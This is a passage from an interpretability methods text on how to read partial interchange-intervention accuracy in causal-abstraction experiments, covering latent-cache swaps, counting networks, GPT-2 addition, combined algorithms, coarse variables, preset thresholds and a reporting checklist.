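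In three newly trained CODI-style models, swapping the latent part of the cache succeeded on 37%, 21% and 43% of pairs, and swapping the prompt part succeeded on 20%, 43% and 14%. Swapping both parts succeeded on 87%, 87% and 91%, well above the sum of the two separate scores in each model. One would expect this if both parts hold the number and an unswapped copy can override a swapped one. In the original checkpoint, however, swapping the latent values alone was sufficient, so a partial score in one checkpoint may be weak evidence about CODI in general.

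The near-perfect scores also need a qualification. The source's own answer must usually be the predicted one, since replacing the whole cache, prompt included, often gives the predicted answer. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested sources that reached the right answer from different numbers, and sources that matched only some of the quantities. Far fewer of these swaps succeeded, so the cache seems to carry more than a finished answer, but not the number of red balls in a form that works in any problem. For $S_1$, the equivalent would be a state that gives 30 when taken from (4, 6, 2) but not from (4, 6, 4).

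"Other" answers can also come from redundancy rather than damage. In Liang and Pan's two-hop experiment, the share of swaps that produced neither problem's answer rose from 8.6% at the opening marker to 17.4% at the first latent step and 19.5% at the second. This rise is consistent with the network mixing the new value with old copies at earlier positions. In the team problem, answers of 26 and 28 would be signs of such a mixture.

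The easiest cause of partial alignment to rule out is that the model can't do the task. Ding and colleagues interpret a swap only if the model solves at least 80% of the unaltered problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed near chance, at 25 to 33%, so they drew no conclusion about where it stores information.

### When the algorithm is wrong

Failures that follow a rule can suggest a better algorithm. For example, if swaps with the source (4, 6, 3) often gave 32 but never 38, the rival formula $(X + Y) \times (1 + Z)$ would become more plausible, although a state that carries only $Z$ would also give 32.

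*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compares several algorithms on a counting task. The network reads 1 to 20 tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of tokens before stopping. One algorithm uses a single counter, which goes up before the trigger and down after it. Another keeps two counters that both go up, and stops when they are equal.

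When the input and output tokens differed, the single counter fitted small recurrent networks better. When both phases used the same token, neither program fitted well under the rotations that DAS normally uses. Grant and colleagues looked at how the states moved and wrote a third program to match, but its IIA was only 58.1%.

Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map, which doesn't have to keep the variables at right angles. In one type of recurrent network, IIA rose above 95% for both the single-counter and two-counter programs. This is possible because the single count is the difference between the two counters, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. They conclude only that one can recover a single-counter variable from the network's states and use it to control the output, not that the network has a separate counter like the one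 they found in the first version of the task.

So an experimenter who responds to a score of 60% by making the alignment map more flexible may get a higher but less informative score. The rival algorithms are worth testing with the same map. If they all improve, the higher score is little reason to prefer the original hypothesis.

The same study shows that "another route" and "wrong algorithm" can be the same finding. Small transformers often solved the counting task without keeping a running count, by going back to the input tokens at each step. A test for this is to replace the whole latest state with one from another sequence. If the network's output doesn't change, the state doesn't carry the count it needs. In the team problem, the claim that the model takes $S_1$ from its latent states would be refuted if the model always took the 8 from the prompt, but not if it did so only when the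 8 conflicted with the swapped 10.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A model might use $S_1$ exactly as predicted on some team problems and do something else on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied this possibility in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained the smallest GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. This model has no latent steps, but its task resembles the team problem and also has 1,000 possible inputs.

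They compared seven simple algorithms, each with one intermediate variable: $X$, $Y$ or $Z$ alone, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. At each of the 12 layers, they used DAS to look for each algorithm's variable in up to 256 dimensions of the residual stream, taking all token positions together.

Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total fitted. In the layers between, everything except the total got partial scores. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but this doesn't show how the model adds, because an algorithm whose only variable is the answer doesn't specify the steps. Among the two-number sums, $X + Y$ scored best. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because the model can attend to $X$ but not yet to $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

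An IIA of 70% could mean that the analysis is mostly right or that the algorithm is completely misleading. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. One criticism of this approach is that it is too rigid, because a single failure excludes an input from the set.

Their alternative is to combine algorithms. A combined model might compute $X + Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, compute $Y + Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three numbers at once. They measure the model's accuracy by its IIA, and how much it explains by its strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies an intermediate step. Assigning every input to the algorithm that computes only the total gives perfect accuracy but zero strength.

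To choose the sets, they build a graph for each algorithm, with the 1,000 inputs as nodes. The edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds and 0 if neither does. A greedy search starts with the inputs that have the most successful connections and adds others as long as the average edge weight stays above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest set gets those inputs, and the search continues with the remaining inputs.

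At layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them could not increase coverage. The threshold therefore determines whether the model seems to follow one algorithm approximately or several algorithms more exactly.

The search picks the sets and scores them on the same graph, which could make an algorithm look better than it is. This is a limited concern for the addition task. If 80% of swaps succeeded at random, the largest set of inputs with no failed swaps between them would contain only about 20 of the 1,000. Swaps with no effect could also produce a perfect set of inputs that share the variable's value, but it would cover at most 10% of the inputs.

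The worry is more serious for the second task, in which GPT-2 evaluates logical expressions, because there are only 64 inputs and each variable has only two values. At perfect IIA, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75%. But a swap with no effect could reach the same figures, because half of the inputs share a value of the first variable and half of the rest share a value of the second. Another combination covered 88%, which is better evidence because it exceeds this baseline.

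Pîslar and colleagues also don't require the sets to follow a rule. Without a rule, a list of problems on which swaps of $S_1$ succeed is hard to use for predicting what will happen on a new problem. If the list consists of the problems with $Z$ up to 5, the experimenter can test that rule on new pairs.

### What share of the inputs follows the algorithm

When only some inputs follow an algorithm, IIA is lower than the share that does. A swap of $S_1$ needs a source problem on which the model stores the team size at the chosen site and a base problem on which it reads the team size from there. Suppose that a share $p$ of the problems meets both conditions, and the rest meet neither. If the experimenter draws the base and the source independently and no swap succeeds by accident,

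$$\mathrm{IIA} \approx p \times p = p^2.$$

So if the algorithm describes 80% of the problems perfectly, IIA is only 0.64. An IIA of 0.60 would mean that about 77% of the problems follow the algorithm. If 7% of the remaining swaps succeed by accident, the score rises from 0.64 to about 0.67.

The formula doesn't show that such a group exists. An IIA of 0.64 could also mean that the model stores $S_1$ on every problem but reads it on only 64% of them, or that every swap has a 36% chance of failing. One can tell these cases apart by sorting the problems into two groups, according to how often swaps into them succeed, and looking at the success rates within and between the groups:

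| Base and source | 80% of problems follow the algorithm | Every problem stores $S_1$, 64% read it | Swaps fail at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the better group | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Only the base in the better group | 0% | 100% | 64% |
| Only the source in the better group | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Neither in the better group | 0% | 0% | 64% |

The experimenter should form the groups from one set of swaps and measure these rates on another. If failures are random, some problems will look better than others in the first set by chance, but the difference will disappear in the second.

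Comparing swap success rates across variables also helps explain partial alignment. Suppose the model computes $S_2$ on 80% of team problems and uses $(X + Y) \times (1 + Z)$ on the other 20%. Both formulas need the team size, so swaps of $S_1$ could succeed on every pair while swaps of $S_2$ succeed on 64%. The model would then always use $S_1$ but have two ways of finishing the calculation.

### A coarser variable

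A swap can also fail because the state holds less information than the hypothesis says. In the remainder task studied by Liang and Pan, for example, the answer is $10 s_2 + 1$, modulo 50, when the last number is 10. Adding 5 to $s_2$ adds 50 and leaves the remainder unchanged, so the answer depends only on $s_2$ modulo 5. Both $s_2 = 7$ and $s_2 = 12$ give 21. A network could therefore solve every problem that ends in 10 by storing only $s_2$ modulo 5, which is 2 in both cases.

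If all the pairs end in 10, swaps can't show whether the network does this, because both hypotheses predict the same answers. The experimenter has to move the states into a problem that needs the full value. The inputs (2, 3, 10) and (1, 11, 10) have $s_2 = 7$ and $s_2 = 12$:

| Base | Answer without a swap | If the states hold $s_2$ | If they hold only $s_2$ modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 10) | 41 | 21 from both | 21 from both |
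| (6, 3, 7) | 34 | 0 from the first, 35 from the second | No reliable difference between the two |

A network that stored only the information each problem needs would solve every problem but fail many swaps. A state from a problem ending in 10 would fail in one ending in 7, but a state from the problem ending in 7 would work in the one ending in 10. If the last numbers range uniformly from 1 to 49, the source state contains everything the base needs in 1,513 of the 2,401 combinations. IIA for $s_2$ would then be about 63%, or about 76% if the network guessed the missing information at random. The partial score would come from a consistent algorithm, and we could predict from the two problems' last numbers which swaps can fail.

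The two-hop network probably doesn't work this way, since linear probes recovered the full $s_2$ almost perfectly at every latent step. A coarser state is more plausible on longer chains, where many updates erase information about earlier numbers. Liang and Pan restored some of the original answers on those chains by patching from clean into corrupted runs. But when both runs share the last number, a patch would restore the same answer whether it carried the exact value or a coarser one.

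In causal abstraction theory, Geiger and colleagues call replacing $s_2$ with its remainder a value merge, because it treats several values as one. They use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show why this can improve an explanation. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Likewise, if 7 and 12 have the same effect on everything that follows, the remainder describes the cause better than the exact number. But this holds only for inputs where the two numbers have the same effect. For problems ending in 7, the merged variable would lose a difference that changes the answer.

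A variable can also be coarse because the network represents it imprecisely. When Grant and colleagues swapped the count in their recurrent networks, IIA fell fairly smoothly as the numbers got larger and as the old and new counts got further apart. Random failures would not have depended on the numbers. Grant and colleagues describe the counts as graded, somewhere between a continuous quantity and a discrete symbol. Part of the pattern may arise because both the networks and DAS were trained on small counts more often than large ones.

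In the team problem, an imprecise $S_1$ would produce near misses. If the swapped state sometimes acts like a team of 9 or 11 instead of 10, the answers will be 27 or 33. The experimenter should therefore record each answer in the "other" category, not just the number of such answers.

### Graded and strict readings

On the graded reading, an IIA of 0.60 measures how well the algorithm approximates the network. This fits the theory's definition of approximate abstraction and is useful for comparisons. If, on the same pairs, $S_1$ scores 0.60 at the third latent step and 0.10 at the second, the third step is the better place to look for $S_1$.

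A network that scores 0.60 could follow the algorithm exactly on 77% of the problems, or it could store an imprecise team size on all of them. The score therefore doesn't mean that the network implements 60% of the algorithm. Networks with these two kinds of failure would behave differently on new problems, so an average over both isn't much use for prediction.

On the strict reading, the 40 failures refute the hypothesis as stated. If the claim is that the model always takes $S_1$ from the third latent state, one reliable failure in a sound test refutes it. The site, the set of inputs or the variable in the claim then has to change. The drawback is that the strict reading does not distinguish a hypothesis that fails on one pair in a thousand from one that fails on every pair.

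The two readings are compatible if used for different purposes. The graded score can help choose between hypotheses. The experimenter can then use the failures to write a narrower claim, such as "the model takes $S_1$ from the third and fourth states when $Z$ is at most 5", and test it strictly on new pairs. The test needs new pairs because one can always find a narrower claim that fits the old ones.

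### Setting a threshold in advance

Researchers who choose the passing score after seeing the results can call almost any partial alignment a success. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) chose theirs beforehand in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a study of how language models keep track of statements such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They used DAS to find a subspace that controls which colour the model gives in one type of context, such as a hypothetical one, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs or the past.

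They didn't apply the threshold to the raw success rate. They used a transfer index,

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{success in other contexts} - \text{success of a random subspace}}{\text{success in the same context} - \text{success of a random subspace}},$$

and decided that 0.7 or more would count as evidence of a shared mechanism. They would call lower values partial if they were still well above random. A random subspace succeeded in up to 38% of cases and the learned one in 100% within its own context, so an index of 0.7 corresponds to a raw score of about 81%.

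| Model | Index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

All three averages pass the 0.7 threshold, but two of the ranges extend below it. Steele and colleagues describe the transfer in Falcon3 as partial, although its average is above the threshold. Fixing the threshold in advance kept them from adjusting it to the results, but doesn't justify treating 0.69 differently from 0.71. For the invented swaps, with the control at 7% and the ceiling at 85%, a similar index would be (0.60 − 0.07) / (0.85 − 0.07) = 0.68, which narrowly fails. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this that the state doesn't hold $S_1$.

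One can also check whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. Ding and colleagues classify a part of the cache as carrying the computation if swapping it succeeds at least 80% of the time and swapping the main alternative succeeds at most 25% of the time. They varied the first threshold between 75 and 90% and the second between 10 and 30%, and none of their 12 main classifications changed. This is reassuring, but most of the success rates were close to 0 or 100%, so the classifications were unlikely to change. A success rate of 60% would fail every version of the rule.

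It also helps to decide beforehand what would make a test uninterpretable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model along directions from a linear probe. The researchers had specified that they would call the outcome uninterpretable if a check of the intervention itself failed. It did fail, so they drew no conclusion for or against a causal role. The equivalent failure in a swap experiment would be a model that often changes its answer when it receives a state from (2, 6, 2), even though that swap should change nothing.

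### What to report

A paper that reports partial alignment should state:

- **The exact claim:** the algorithm, the variable, the site, and whether the model recomputed the later steps
- **The outcomes:** how many swaps gave the counterfactual, base, source and other answers, with the numbers in the last group
- **The pairs:** how the researchers chose them, which problems they excluded, and what the model scores on real problems with the required values
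- **The controls:** the results for same-value pairs, random subspaces and whole-state swaps on the same pairs
- **The pattern of failures:** success rates by base, source and size of the numbers, and whether a rule found on one set of pairs holds on another
- **The alternatives:** the scores of rival algorithms and coarser variables under the same kind of alignment map
- **The threshold:** its value, when the researchers chose it, and what they had agreed to treat as no result
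- **The variation:** results for each training run of the model and each run of DAS, not only the best one

A careful summary of the invented swaps might read: "Swapping the third latent state gave the answer predicted for the new $S_1$ on 60 of 100 pairs. In 30 of the 40 failures, the model kept its original answer. We have not yet tested whether the model got the old team size from the prompt or from another latent step."
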